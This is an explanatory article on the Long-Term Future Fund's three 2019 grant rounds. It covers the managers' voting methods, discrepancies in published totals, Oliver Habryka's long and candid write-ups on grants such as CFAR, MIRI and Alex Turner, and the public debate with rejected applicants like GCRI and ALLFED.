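# The Long-Term Future Fund's detailed grant write-ups of 2019 and how they were received

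## The fund and its three grant rounds of 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund is a charitable fund that pools donations and grants them to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It favours research on existential risks (events that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future for good), especially work on making advanced artificial intelligence safe. The fund is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. In 2019 it paid out about $1.76 million in three grant rounds, much of it to individuals with short track records. Its managers published their reasons for these grants, often at far greater length and more frankly than donors were used to. Readers admired the explanations but attacked some of the grants, and an argument followed about how open a funder can reasonably be.

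### Who gives, who decides and who pays

The fund is one of the EA Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity registered in Britain and the United States, built in early 2017. Donors choose among four funds, and managers who know the field decide where the money goes. The other three funds cover global development, animal welfare and the effective altruism community.

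The Centre for Effective Altruism (2018), in *EA Funds an update from CEA*, gave two reasons for the arrangement: many people set up a recurring donation and seldom review it, and a few better-informed people could do the research for all donors instead of each donor repeating it. CEA recommended the funds to donors who wanted to save time, but conceded that people deeply involved in the community might do better on their own, for instance by backing an early project they knew about. By August 2018 the platform had passed on, or was passing on, more than $5 million to around 50 organisations.

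The managers only recommend grants. CEA, the legal grantmaker in 2019, did its own due diligence, checking that each grant was legal, practicable and within CEA's charitable purposes. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) began its April report on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, with a warning that every grant listed was still only a recommendation. When a reader asked how closely CEA would follow the list, Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, guessed that one or two grants would fail for logistical reasons and the rest would go through. The managers were unpaid and had other jobs, which limited how much they could find out about applicants.

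### From one manager to a committee

Until the summer of 2018, Nick Beckstead ran both the Long-Term Future Fund and the community fund by himself while working at the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation with billions of dollars behind it. He was supposed to use the two funds for grants that he wanted to make but could not make through his employer. He explained in the Centre for Effective Altruism's update that he found fewer of these than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own budget in these areas was growing so fast. He could have searched for more, but he thought his time was better spent on his main job. Donations piled up, and by July 2018 critics on the forum were complaining that the money sat unspent for too long, that it went to established organisations over new ones, and that the funds got too little attention.

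Beckstead's last grants addressed the first complaint but not the second. In July 2018 he emptied both funds, granting $917,002 from the Long-Term Future Fund to four organisations and $525,818 from the community fund, about $1.44 million to five organisations in all (Beckstead, 2018). More than half of the long-term money, $488,994, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning, got $174,021. CEA itself got $162,537, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, got $91,450.

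Beckstead explained his reasoning in less than a page. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to staff numbers, with somewhat more for MIRI. He suggested that the recipients spend the money on saving their employees' time, for example through better electronics or childcare, because a lack of funding limited their work much less than it once had. He referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinion of the organisations. The grants would have disappointed any donor who had hoped the fund would find opportunities that a large foundation had missed.

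CEA admitted that it had let the platform slide while its staff worked on other projects, and that it should have said so earlier. In October the Centre for Effective Altruism, in *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, handed the Long-Term Future Fund to five people. Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur who had helped build the original EA Forum, took the chair. Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu and Habryka joined him, with Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation as advisers. (Fallshaw stepped down the following summer and Wage became chair, as the Centre for Effective Altruism (2019) announced in *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*.)

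CEA expected a committee of five to put more hours into finding and checking grants than one manager could, and to have wider personal networks. It also expected more people to learn how to make grants. A committee would have more capacity for detailed write-ups, so fuller explanations were part of the plan before the new managers wrote any. CEA worried most that a group would fail to agree, or would agree on bad decisions, and it left each fund's team to devise its own way of voting.

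The committee had to start quickly because CEA wanted grants out before the December giving season. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) reported more than 50 applications from smaller projects and five grants totaling $95,500, out of about $120,000 available. MIRI received $40,000, and the rest went to a summer school on AI safety, an online forecasting community, a one-day meeting of AI researchers and Ought, a nonprofit trying out alignment ideas in practical applications. Each grant got a paragraph of explanation. The managers left some money unspent because they had not had time to evaluate applications that looked promising. They estimated that funding all the small projects they would have liked to support would have taken about $250,000.

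The forum discussion of that report, which Zhu, Toner and colleagues (2018) had cross-posted as *November 2018*, contains the best short case for a fund of this kind. One commenter disputed the common belief that Open Philanthropy's wealth had made money plentiful. He argued that it was plentiful for established medium-sized and large organisations, whose growth was limited by hiring and management, but that small, unproven projects were still short of money, advice and people willing to vouch for them. He put these projects' funding gap at more than $1 million. A manager broadly agreed, but would not have wanted to give small projects much more than $1 million through the simple process the fund then had.

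### How the managers chose the April grants

For the first round of 2019, the fund took applications for about a month. The managers then reopened applications for another two weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000, roughly six times what the fund had available to grant the previous November. Almost 100 people and organisations applied. The managers recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, and the donation equalled more than three quarters of that total.

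The report described the method in half a sentence, as a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion. The detail came out because a reader asked for it. Each write-up carried the name of the manager most excited about the grant, and the reader thought this might give the impression that one person's opinion had settled each case. Habryka answered in the comments under the Long-Term Future Fund's post. The managers had started with this procedure:

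1. They put every application into a shared spreadsheet with a column for each manager and adviser.
2. Over the following weeks each person reviewed the applications mostly alone and gave each a score from -5 to +5, abstaining where there was a conflict of interest.
3. In a series of video calls they went through every application that at least one person thought a good idea. They agreed who would interview the applicant or contact referees, and took up the results on the next call.
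4. Between calls Habryka held one-to-one conversations with applicants and with other managers, some of them about deeper disagreements, such as whether a whole approach could work or how much money should go to individuals.
5. Everyone revised their scores. By the end almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

Some of the managers were unhappy with this. Habryka thought it pushed them towards consensus, so that the applications at the top of the sheet were ones that everybody found vaguely good but nobody was necessarily excited about. Adding up scores can have this effect. Suppose five managers each give a harmless project +1, for a total of 5. A second project gets +5 from one manager who has studied it closely, -1 from two who have doubts and 0 from the other two, for a total of 3. The second project ranks lower, although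 it is the only one that any manager strongly supports.

So in the second half of the review month they tried another spreadsheet, in which each manager proposed how to spend two slices of the budget, 15% and 45%. Grants in a manager's 15% went ahead mostly at that manager's discretion, unless a colleague vetoed them. The managers then added up the allocations from the 45% slices until the money ran out. On a budget the size of the final list, 15% comes to about $138,000, enough for four grants of $30,000 on one person's judgement. If all five managers had used their full 15%, three quarters of the budget would have been allocated this way, so the veto mattered a good deal.

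The two methods gave nearly the same list. The second added one grant and dropped another, and the committee went with the second. The worry about lukewarm consensus may therefore have been overdone, and Habryka's remark that nearly every successful application already had two fairly strong supporters supports this. But the test was weak, because the same people used both methods within a few weeks, and they had already discussed most of the applications and changed their scores before they tried the second. For a clean comparison, they would have had to make the 15% and 45% allocations before the calls began.

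Habryka also listed common reasons for turning applications down. Some plans seemed good, but he did not have enough time to judge the applicant. He could not follow some of the others, and some had little to do with effective altruism or carried a risk of harm that the applicant had not thought about. He expected many to fail, often because they were too ambitious for their resources. A few applicants had asked for less than the fund's minimum of $10,000.

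The minimum existed because small grants took CEA nearly as much work as large ones. Habryka estimated the overhead at about $2,000 per grant, though this was his own rough figure and not CEA's. One reader with a professional interest in money transfers found that surprisingly high. Another accepted the figure for the sake of argument but said it still did not justify the minimum. This reader argued that a $5,000 grant might do $50,000 worth of good, so the managers should count the $2,000 as a cost and fund the project anyway.

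### Three rounds and their totals

CEA had planned rounds for November, February and June. In 2019 the February round slipped to April and the June round to August, while the November round took place as planned. Published totals for the same round often differ. The table shows the amounts the fund paid.

| Round | Payout date given | Grants paid | Total paid | Other totals in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
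| April 2019 | 21 March 2019 | 21 | $875,150 | $923,150 |
| August 2019 | 31 August 2019 | 13 | $415,697 | $439,197 and $445,697 |
| November 2019 | 22 November 2019 | 15 | $466,000 | $471,000 |

According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the larger figure for April is what the managers recommended and the smaller is what CEA paid. The $48,000 difference comes from two recommendations that CEA did not fund, one of $28,000 and one of $20,000. The money cannot have been paid on the March payout date, because the whole list was still awaiting CEA's checks when the report came out in April.

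The August discrepancy is clerical. In *Tetraspace Grouping's Shortform*, the forum user Tetraspace Grouping noticed that the grants on the fund's page added up to $415,697, while the totals printed above and below them were $445,697 and $439,197. Someone replied that both figures were left over from a draft. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) now has the right sum, but the forum version from the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) still has $439,197 above a list that adds up to $409,197. The two lists differ by $6,500 because the grant to the writer Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg is $13,500 in the forum version and $20,000 on the fund's page. Each leftover total is $30,000 too high for the list it belongs to, possibly because a grant of that size was dropped late, though nobody confirmed this.

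The August total of $415,697 also understates the round, because it covers only the grants that were paid. The managers had recommended another $150,000 for CFAR and $10,000 for a researcher, Jake Coble, but paid neither because CFAR found the money elsewhere and Coble chose a different project. April's $923,150 is the amount recommended, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

In November, Habryka (2019) published a shorter report, which gives the total as $466,000 at the top and $471,000 at the bottom of the list of grants. The fifteen grants add up to $466,000.

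The fund made 49 grants in 2019, totalling $1,756,847. This was close to the roughly $2 million a year that the committee had thought, in November 2018, it could comfortably give away. The managers had also thought then that about 40% might go to smaller projects and 60% to established organisations, but the actual mix was very different. MIRI, CFAR and Ought received $250,000 between them, about 14% of the year's total, all of it in April. Nearly everything else went to individuals and to small or new projects, and the median grant in each of the three rounds was $30,000. Fifteen months after Beckstead's last payout, the fund was making the kind of grants its critics had asked for.

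Many of these grants were high-variance, meaning that each would probably achieve little but had a small chance of achieving a great deal. People in the field use the term "hits-based giving" for choosing grants for the expected value of the whole set and accepting that most will fail.

The approach makes most sense if a few projects do far more good than the rest, and Habryka believed something like this. In the April report he wrote that he expected the impact of projects, people and causes to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, probably a log-normal one, in which a handful of cases account for most of the total. When he considered whether MIRI should get more money, this idea gave him reasons both for and against. A funder should keep giving to the best organisations well past the usual point if they are that much better, but it is better to fund many different things and learn from the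 results if nobody can yet tell which organisations those are. Habryka admitted he had a lot of trouble putting bounds on his uncertainty about which projects lay in the tail.

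## What the detailed write-ups said

Donors could read about doubts like these because Habryka published them, and he wrote nearly all of the text that made the 2019 reports unusually long. The 23 write-ups in the April report total about 12,500 words, excluding headings, and the table divides them by author.

| Manager | Write-ups | Words | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | 15 | about 11,400 | 760 |
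| Alex Zhu | 3 | about 760 | 250 |
| Matt Wage | 4 | about 300 | 75 |
| Helen Toner | 1 | 72 | 72 |

The Long-Term Future Fund's April report has 15 write-ups under Habryka's name, including two for recommendations that CEA never funded, though both he and a commenter put the number at 14 in the forum discussion. They make up 91% of the words. About 2,500 of those words are quotations from applications, which leaves nearly 600 words of explanation per grant. His shortest write-up, 216 words on Eli Tyre's work for the rationality community, is longer than Wage's longest, more than half of which Wage had copied from the previous round. If Habryka had written at Wage's length, the 23 write-ups would have totaled about 2,300 words.

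The managers attributed the difference to how much time each of them had. Habryka also had help from Ben Pace, a colleague at LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Habryka disclosed in the fund's August report that they had written his share of both rounds together. They discussed the grants, divided them up, wrote separate drafts and revised these until they matched Habryka's thinking. The work was spread a little more evenly in August, when Habryka wrote nine of the fourteen write-ups, Zhu four, Toner one and Wage none.

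### A forty-word explanation and a long one

Wage used forty words to explain a $40,000 grant to Shahar Avin, who studied AI strategy through role-play exercises. He wrote that the money would pay for a research assistant and other research expenses, that the managers thought well of Avin's earlier work, with a link to one report, and that several people they trusted had recommended him. He did not tell donors who these people were, what they or the managers admired, or what might go wrong.

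Habryka's write-up of a $25,000 grant to the AI Safety Camp covers most of these questions. The camp brings aspiring alignment researchers together for several weeks of online work and nine days in person. The write-up opens with an excerpt from the application, in which the organisers describe the programme and the questionnaires they use to follow participants' careers. Habryka then explains that past participants had told him broadly good things, that he liked the camp's emphasis on rigorous reasoning, and that he thought people in Europe had few other ways into the field.

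He also had doubts. Reviews of earlier camps suggested that personal conflicts had affected many participants, and he was not sure he had seen significant results. He worried that if the camp became Europe's main meeting place for alignment research and turned out to be mediocre, it could do lasting damage to the field there.

He also disclosed that the decision drew on the judgment of the participants and of Nicole Ross, who worked on CEA's own grants programme and had considered funding the camp. The fund published some of her concerns, including that the camp might put off the most talented people and that a residential event could lead to harm such as sexual harassment. Finally, he said he would want to talk with the organisers a fair bit more before recommending another grant.

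Not every long write-up has all these parts. The April ones on MIRI and CFAR have no application excerpt, and the one on the researcher Alex Turner has no renewal terms. The terms were also not binding. The camp's organisers applied again in August, sooner than Habryka had expected, and he recommended $41,000 without having had the conversation he had set as a condition. Readers could see this because he had published the condition four months earlier, whereas Wage's forty-word write-up on Avin included no condition they could check. Habryka called the camp's grant the one he was least certain about that round. In an addendum, he admitted that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event, a summer school with some of the same organisers.

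### The rule behind the long write-ups

Habryka began his write-ups in both rounds by saying he felt that funders in effective altruism gave little feedback. He would therefore explain what had really convinced him, what made him hesitate, and which general beliefs lay behind his choices, to help people understand his later decisions. For some grants, he thought there were easier or more publicly defensible arguments, but he still gave the ones that had convinced him and apologised that some would be hard to follow.

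The $30,000 grant to Tegan McCaslin, who wanted to do independent research on AI forecasting, is an example of the rule in practice. She had recently left AI Impacts, a research group, and was looking for a new position. Habryka told readers that he recommended the grant because he wanted people who had already earned trust in the field to have enough money to search properly, without putting short-term income first. The little he had read of her work seemed thorough and promising to him, but he said that this was not his reason. If she applied again in six months to do solo research, he would spend significantly more time reading her output.

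Writing this way meant publishing a lot of criticism of projects the fund was supporting. In August Habryka warned readers not to take the criticism as his overall view of the grants, which was highly positive. He often funded a project that fell short of what he would have designed because it was one of the few available of a kind he thought important. He also estimated, very roughly, that the August round as a whole was 25% less cost-effective than April's.

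### One productivity coach, two explanations

That summer a sister fund, the EA Meta Fund, published its reasons in a more conventional way. It supports projects that bring people, money or information to other charitable work. EA Meta Fund's *July 2019* (2019) covers nine grants at roughly 325 words each, more than four times Wage's average and less than half of Habryka's. The managers wrote as "we" and gave each grant a category, such as "talent leverage, early-stage". In six of the nine write-ups they used the same sentence to say that they expected more value from the experiment than from the grant's direct impact. They wrote that they had taken risks and reservations into account but would not discuss them. They did mention a few, such as that the two founders of HIPE, a careers network for British civil servants, were now busy mainly with other projects.

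The shorter explanations were better in that they contained more arithmetic. RC Forward, a service that helps Canadians give to foreign charities tax-efficiently, had moved $3.3 million in 2018 on a budget of about $50,000. The managers pointed out that it would cover its costs if it had caused even 2% of those donations ($66,000). Habryka did not estimate a grant's return per dollar in any of his April write-ups.

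Both funds gave $23,000 to Lynette Bye, a productivity coach for people in effective altruism. The EA Meta Fund's managers wrote about 290 words on her. They found her evaluation of her own impact fairly compelling, since clients reported significant increases in productive hours. They thought that even a small fraction of the reported gain would probably pay for the coaching.

Habryka wrote about 810 words and was much more critical of the evidence. Bye had published around 60 testimonials, none containing a negative remark. An unbiased sample would have included some complaints, so he thought the testimonials should not change his view much, and he suspected that she had collected them with a grant in mind. He preferred another applicant's approach of asking people to write to the fund anonymously. He thought young coaches usually lacked the work experience for the job, and that Bye barely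 met his standard. In her favour, she seemed to produce small improvements reliably, which he believed many coaches could not do.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference between the funds. Bye's grant was one of three in August that other managers liked better than Habryka did, and he wrote about them only because he had more time. He admitted that the fund might not have made any of the three if he had been deciding alone. Still, a donor who read only the Meta Fund's version would not have known that another funder had looked at Bye's testimonials and discounted them.

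### Alex Turner's working methods

Alex Turner was a third-year PhD student in computer science who supported himself by teaching. He asked for money to spend more time on alignment, and the fund gave him $30,000. He had been working on impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires.

An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to turn everything within reach into paperclips. An impact measure is a formula for how much the system changes its surroundings. Designers can subtract the result from the system's reward, so that it makes a few thousand paperclips and leaves the rest of the world alone.

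It is hard to define "change" in a way that a clever system cannot get around. Turner's proposal, Attainable Utility Preservation, measures change in the system's own abilities. It compares each action with doing nothing, and penalizes the action if it would make the system much better or much worse at achieving a range of other goals. Seizing a steel mill would bring a large penalty because it greatly affects what else the system could do, while bending one more piece of wire hardly affects this.

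Habryka admired how Turner had got this far. On LessWrong, Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks and asked for advice about what to study. He had started working on open problems long before finishing the usual reading, and had shown his ideas to critics early. He had made original contributions quickly and had recently collaborated with the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

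The research itself impressed Habryka much less. He thought that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment, and various other researchers had told him the same. Such work might even draw attention away from better approaches and bring doubtful philosophical assumptions into the field. He asked readers to take the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process, not of his research direction.

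Funding a researcher with good working habits can make sense even if you expect their current problem to lead nowhere, because they may move on to a better problem or other people may copy their habits. Habryka hoped to fund more people who followed Turner's example. But he thought he would have recommended less money or none if some alignment researchers whose judgment he trusted had not been excited about impact measures. He mostly deferred to them because he did not spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view.

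The grant therefore depended on unnamed supporters, as Avin's had. Readers of the longer write-up at least knew that informed people disagreed about the research, that Habryka leaned towards the sceptics, and that the endorsements had decided the outcome.

### CFAR and the question of conditions

CFAR's $150,000 was the largest grant of the April round, and Habryka's 1,510-word write-up includes a long list of reasons to hesitate. He first credited CFAR's introductory workshops with making some participants much better at their work on existential risk, drawing others into the field and, above all, spreading habits of good argument. One was Double Crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for the underlying question whose answer would change both their minds. Habryka thought these habits mattered because the early arguments for worrying about AI were hard to test by experiment,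 so people needed to be able to judge them by reasoning.

He was much less sure about CFAR's future. All of its founding staff and many other early employees had left, and he expected organisations to get a lot worse when that happened. The remaining staff did not seem excited by the introductory workshops, which he considered one of CFAR's best ways to have a large impact. CFAR was struggling to attract talented people, and its emphasis had moved from finding the truth towards personal productivity. He also wrote that the executive director, Anna Salamon, had become much less involved, but added in a note that he was no longer certain of this after talking to her.

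Timing was the deciding factor in the grant to CFAR. CFAR had cancelled its fundraiser the previous autumn because it had made mistakes over a decision by a community dispute panel and did not want to ask for donations before investigating and publishing a statement. Habryka thought this was right, and that without a grant CFAR might have to lay off much of its staff. He had not had time to form a view of its future, so he recommended enough money to carry it to the next grant round.

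In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's post, a reader asked why CFAR should get so much unrestricted money if there were so many concerns. The reader also asked whether a smaller grant might push CFAR towards supporting itself from workshop fees, and how Habryka would learn anything if CFAR carried on as before. Another reader did not want CFAR to rely on fees, because free workshops could reach influential AI researchers who had no interest in effective altruism. The first reader accepted this but still wanted fees as a fallback that could support a core staff through a bad year.

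Habryka replied that he had considered a conditional grant for quite a while but decided against it, because changes that look easy from outside are often hard for good reasons. He also thought that conditions encourage an organisation to do the minimum required and make it harder for the two sides to be open with each other. He preferred to give money without conditions and say clearly what would lead him to give more. Over the following weeks he planned to talk to most of CFAR's staff. He would then recommend changes and make funding conditional on them, decide that CFAR needed no more money from the fund, or accept its existing plans. Since conditional funding was one of the possible outcomes, his objection was mostly to setting conditions before he knew the organisation well.

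The reader suggested that the crux was whether the mechanism behind CFAR's past impact had already broken. Habryka agreed that this was the crux but believed the mechanism had not broken. Much of his own write-up supports the opposite view, because the departed staff and the old emphasis on truth-seeking were a large part of what he had valued. The grant is easier to justify as a way to gain time. CFAR could not easily have rebuilt its staff after mass dismissals, while a few months of funding gave Habryka the chance to find out who was right.

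By August Habryka was still confused about CFAR's long-term plans, although the managers recommended another $150,000. He explained his confusion using the idea of legibility, from James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, by which he meant how easily outsiders can understand and monitor an organisation's work. The Against Malaria Foundation is very legible, because it buys bednets and donors can check that it has handed them out. CFAR did many different things and deliberately avoided simple measures of success. Habryka thought it had gone somewhat too far, though he also believed that chasing simple measures invites people to game them.

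Outsiders could judge an organisation like CFAR mainly by how much they trusted its people. Habryka did trust them, partly because he had made many of his best strategic decisions at CFAR events. He warned that this evidence would probably not convince anyone else, and readers who doubted CFAR in April did have little reason to change their minds in August.

### MIRI and room for more funding

Habryka had far fewer doubts about MIRI, yet it received $50,000, a third of what CFAR got. He compared its aim, a basic theory of intelligent agents, to the foundational work of Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. He cited as a sign of progress an algorithm that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He did not know how useful this result would be, but it made him more hopeful about MIRI's methods. He was also willing to trust the core staff even when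 he could not follow their reasons, because they had worked on alignment when it brought neither money nor status.

He kept the grant small because MIRI's finances were solid, so an extra dollar would do less there. Funders call this consideration "room for more funding". They compare what a donation would do now with what it would have done earlier in the project's life, and stop giving once the returns have fallen sharply.

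Habryka then argued against relying on this test. He thought much of a project's value comes from things that stay the same as it grows, such as its core staff, its general philosophy and its choice of problem. If impact is heavy-tailed, differences between projects in these things can easily outweigh diminishing returns. As an invented example, suppose one project does 100 times as much good per dollar as an ordinary one, and growth has cut the value of its next dollar by 90%. That dollar still does ten times as much good as a dollar given to the ordinary project.

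The result then depends on how well the funder can tell better projects from worse ones. If impact is log-normal, as Habryka guessed, and one project looks R times as good as another, the ratio of their expected impacts is only R^k, where k = s²/(s² + e²). Here s² is the variance of true impact on a logarithmic scale, and e² is the variance of the funder's errors on the same scale. When the errors are as large as the real differences, k is one half, and a project that looks 100 times as good is about ten times as good on average. If diminishing returns take away the same 90%, that advantage disappears.

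This calculation, which Habryka did not do himself, shows why his doubts about who was in the tail mattered so much. He also thought too much money could do harm, because an organisation might hire too fast or lose focus, and a large budget attracts people with bad motives. He remained confused about whether MIRI should get more, and promised to think about it before the next round. The $50,000 therefore followed the usual test he had just criticised, and the argument about heavy tails did not change the amount. He said, though, that he would think very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars to give away each year.

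### Manheim and Chambers in August

In August Habryka again backed a person whose project did not excite him. David Manheim received $30,000 for two to three months of work on how states and companies might behave as AI systems grow stronger. Habryka conceded that he had read little research in international relations, but he suspected that it was of significantly lower quality than most science because researchers can run few experiments and political pressure distorts their work.

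Manheim also worked on biological risks, and Habryka complained that people in that field often kept their reasons secret. He feared an information cascade, in which everyone believes something because everyone else does, and no one can check the original argument. In Turner's case he had deferred to experts whose judgment he trusted, but he felt unable to do so here because he could not see how the experts had reached their conclusions.

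Manheim, however, explained his thinking publicly in blog posts, comments and a paper, where others could argue with it. Habryka wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant without this record, and that he would hesitate to fund Manheim again if Manheim stopped adding to it. Habryka had set much the same standard of openness for his own write-ups.

A $36,635 grant freed Chris Chambers, a professor at Cardiff, from teaching so that he could persuade journals to adopt Registered Reports. In this format, before anyone collects the data, a journal reviews the plan of a study and agrees to publish the results. Journals otherwise favour striking results, so failed studies often go unpublished, and researchers are tempted to report whichever outcome looks good. Habryka relied heavily on an analysis by Hauke Hillebrandt of Let's Fund, and would probably not have felt comfortable recommending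 the grant without it.

He thought that the format would help, but he disagreed with Chambers's goal of requiring it for all clinical trials, which he feared could leave clinical science worse off. His example was 100 possible treatments for a disease, each unlikely to work, of which perhaps one will. Under the existing system, the failures appear in minor journals, while a success goes to a major journal and becomes widely known. If every trial had to be a Registered Report, the major journal would have to decide what to accept before seeing any results. All 100 plans would look equally unpromising, so it would accept none, and few people would hear about the treatment that worked.

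Habryka also objected that the criteria for the final review did not mention clear writing or what the results meant for theory, and that the format might add paperwork to a field that already had too much.

His example leaves out successes due to luck. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of looking effective in a trial, about five of the 99 useless ones will do so. A journal that waits for positive results would then have about six, and five of them would be false. A real success in a minor journal could also justify a second, larger trial, and the plan for that trial would no longer look unpromising. Habryka was still right that journals have limited space and that readers want important results first.

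He did not expect the format to become compulsory. He thought that at most 10% to 30% of the top publications in a field would ever use it, which would bring most of the benefit without the harm he feared. He supported Chambers partly because he expected Chambers to fall well short of his goal.

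## The case for publishing the real reasons for a grant

In the comments under the Long-Term Future Fund's April report, a reader objected that one of Habryka's grants lacked the evidence effective altruism requires. Habryka replied that funders should first give money to whatever they think will do the most good, without limiting themselves to evidence they can easily convey to others. He said they should then put significant resources into explaining what they can of their reasons and intuitions, and actively look for counterarguments that would change their minds.

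Suppose a fund manager has worked with an applicant for a year and thinks she is exceptional. That experience is good evidence for the manager but weak evidence for a stranger who reads about it. A funder who had to justify every grant to strangers would ignore it, and would probably favour applicants with degrees and published papers.

Habryka expected the disputed write-up to communicate his actual reasons to someone who knew the field, but not necessarily to convince a completely independent observer. The reader accepted that strong reasoning could make up for a lack of outside evidence, but still disagreed with Habryka about whether his reasoning was strong enough.

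### What openness was meant to achieve

Habryka had spent so much time on the April write-ups partly so that donors could see what kinds of project the fund was likely to support and decide whether to give to it. He guessed that most donors wanted the managers to feel comfortable taking risks, but he was not confident of this. The fund's web page already warned donors that it looked for early-stage projects without strong track records, but reading about 23 actual grants gives them a much better idea of what that means.

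Donors who chose a fund to save time can still use a report this long. They can read three or four write-ups, decide whether the reasoning is sound, and leave the rest to the managers. One regular donor in the thread, who clearly wanted to delegate in this way, asked whether the managers would ever pass money to the EA Meta Fund if that fund had better opportunities to improve the long-term future. If not, donors would have to compare the two funds' grants themselves, which defeated the purpose of having a fund.

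Applicants could learn from the write-ups too, and one reader now had a better idea of what to pitch to the fund. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, had asked for $150,000 and received $70,000. Habryka explained that nobody worked on Metaculus full-time and that he expected it to struggle until someone did. If it found a competent person, he could imagine strongly recommending the full amount. Because he published this instead of emailing it privately to Metaculus, others running good projects in their spare time could learn that having no full-time staff was a problem.

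Another commenter thought this mattered because the movement had too few people able to vet projects. Mostly insiders knew what funders look for, and public discussion of grants was one of the few ways for everyone else to learn it. On this view, openness most helps people who don't know any grantmakers personally.

Habryka also hoped that readers would correct him, and wrote that a strong argument against any of his reasoning would be "a great win". Most of the corrections in the thread were small. Habryka had praised Eli Tyre for facilitating a conversation between two AI researchers. Tyre pointed out that he had been one of several facilitators, and Habryka changed the wording. Other readers found mistakes in his estimate of what it cost CEA to process a grant, and he revised it. The most substantial replies came from people the fund had turned down.

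### Answering rejected applicants in public

Habryka offered to explain publicly why unsuccessful applicants had not received a grant, if they asked in the comments. He thought feedback would be particularly valuable for about seven of them, and he planned to send it to them privately first and then ask whether he could publish it. He would not release a list of rejected applicants without their consent, though he suggested that future application forms could include a box to tick to give it.

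The offer of public feedback to rejected applicants went further than explaining successful grants. Several applicants accepted it even though they risked public criticism and would get only the feedback, whereas a recipient criticized in a write-up at least had the money.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies worldwide disasters such as nuclear war, had the longest exchange with Habryka. He warned that policy in this area was not his speciality and that he had held only weak opinions about the application. He had the impression that GCRI wrote mainly for policymakers, and he was not very excited about approaching them while the field's understanding of strategy was at such an early stage. He also did not think GCRI was trying to resolve what he considered the fundamental confusions about global catastrophic risk.

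Seth Baum replied for GCRI. He thanked Habryka for doing extra work that would help the field, and then took issue with him on four points:

- **Audience.** Policymakers were only one of GCRI's audiences, along with effective altruists, risk experts, other scholars and companies. Habryka had drawn on a paper about the probability of nuclear war, which GCRI had written for policymakers partly because its sponsor required this. If GCRI had known that its audience would matter, it would have addressed the question in its proposal. Baum suggested more back-and-forth during reviews.
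- **Policy outreach.** People who did no policy work tended to be much less comfortable with it than people who did. Baum also distinguished outreach from research on policy. If funders were unsure what outreach to do, they had a reason to pay for the research.
- **Reviewers.** Someone who knew the subject should have judged the parts that Habryka did not know well. Baum recommended peer review and volunteered to do some himself. He added that reviewers in the sciences tend to favour their own fields, which may put interdisciplinary groups such as GCRI at a disadvantage.
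- **Fundamental questions.** GCRI had written about several, including how much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe that some people survive. It wanted to do more of this, but nearly all its funding had been for narrower work on particular risks.

Habryka agreed strongly that much of the best work crosses disciplines and that the movement lacked grantmakers who could assess it. He did not accept the last point. He had read about six of GCRI's papers during the review and two more since, and he thought the broad ones mostly covered familiar material. The nuclear paper was the one that had helped him understand the world better. His test, which he admitted was a poor one, was whether research would help the best people at MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute make better decisions.

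Baum conceded that experts would find parts of the overviews familiar. He had also toned down the bolder claims in one of them, a paper on the long-term course of civilisation, because its many authors had to agree. He still thought GCRI's main ideas had held up well. Other researchers had since reached similar conclusions about the overlap between AI's near-term and long-term risks, though he did not know whether GCRI had influenced them.

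The argument shows that Baum and Habryka had very different views of what GCRI should do. Baum wanted money for broad, cross-cutting work, while the paper Habryka valued most was a commissioned study of a single risk. GCRI could hardly have learned of this difference from a standard rejection letter.

But GCRI still did not know why it had been rejected. Habryka said during the exchange that he had recommended the application, though not very strongly. He had only one vote and thought GCRI would have done better to address the other managers' doubts than his own, but those doubts remained private. Baum accepted this explanation but suggested making it clear to other applicants, since it had not been obvious to him. Publishing Habryka's real reasons could therefore still leave out the ones that had decided the matter.

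### Objections that readers could answer

ALLFED, a group that plans for feeding people after a global catastrophe, had applied for a grant to study disasters that knock out electricity, such as an extreme solar storm. It estimated, with more than 95% confidence, that this work would do more good per dollar than additional work on AI safety. Habryka thought ALLFED's work was decent, but he doubted that the collapse of civilisation was an important enough problem. He also thought ALLFED assumed too quickly that food shortages were the main danger.

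David Denkenberger of ALLFED replied that after a nuclear war, people might have enough stored food to keep a tenth of the population alive for five years, until farming recovered. If they shared it equally, it would run out in six months and everyone would starve. He had asked eight researchers how cost-effective it was to prepare for disasters that destroy agriculture, and their answers varied by a factor of nearly 10,000. When informed people disagree this much, neither ALLFED's confidence nor Habryka's doubts should count for much.

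Habryka had also mentioned relatively bad experiences with parts of ALLFED's team. Denkenberger asked for the details in private, to protect the people involved. Readers could not check this damaging remark, and ALLFED could not properly answer it.

Jeffrey Ladish's case turned out better. He had asked for money to spend five months finding out whether anyone could usefully prepare to rebuild civilisation after a collapse. Habryka published parts of the application and a list of questions whose answers could change his mind. The questions included whether civilisation could collapse completely if fewer than 90% of people died, and whether a recovered civilisation would be any safer than ours.

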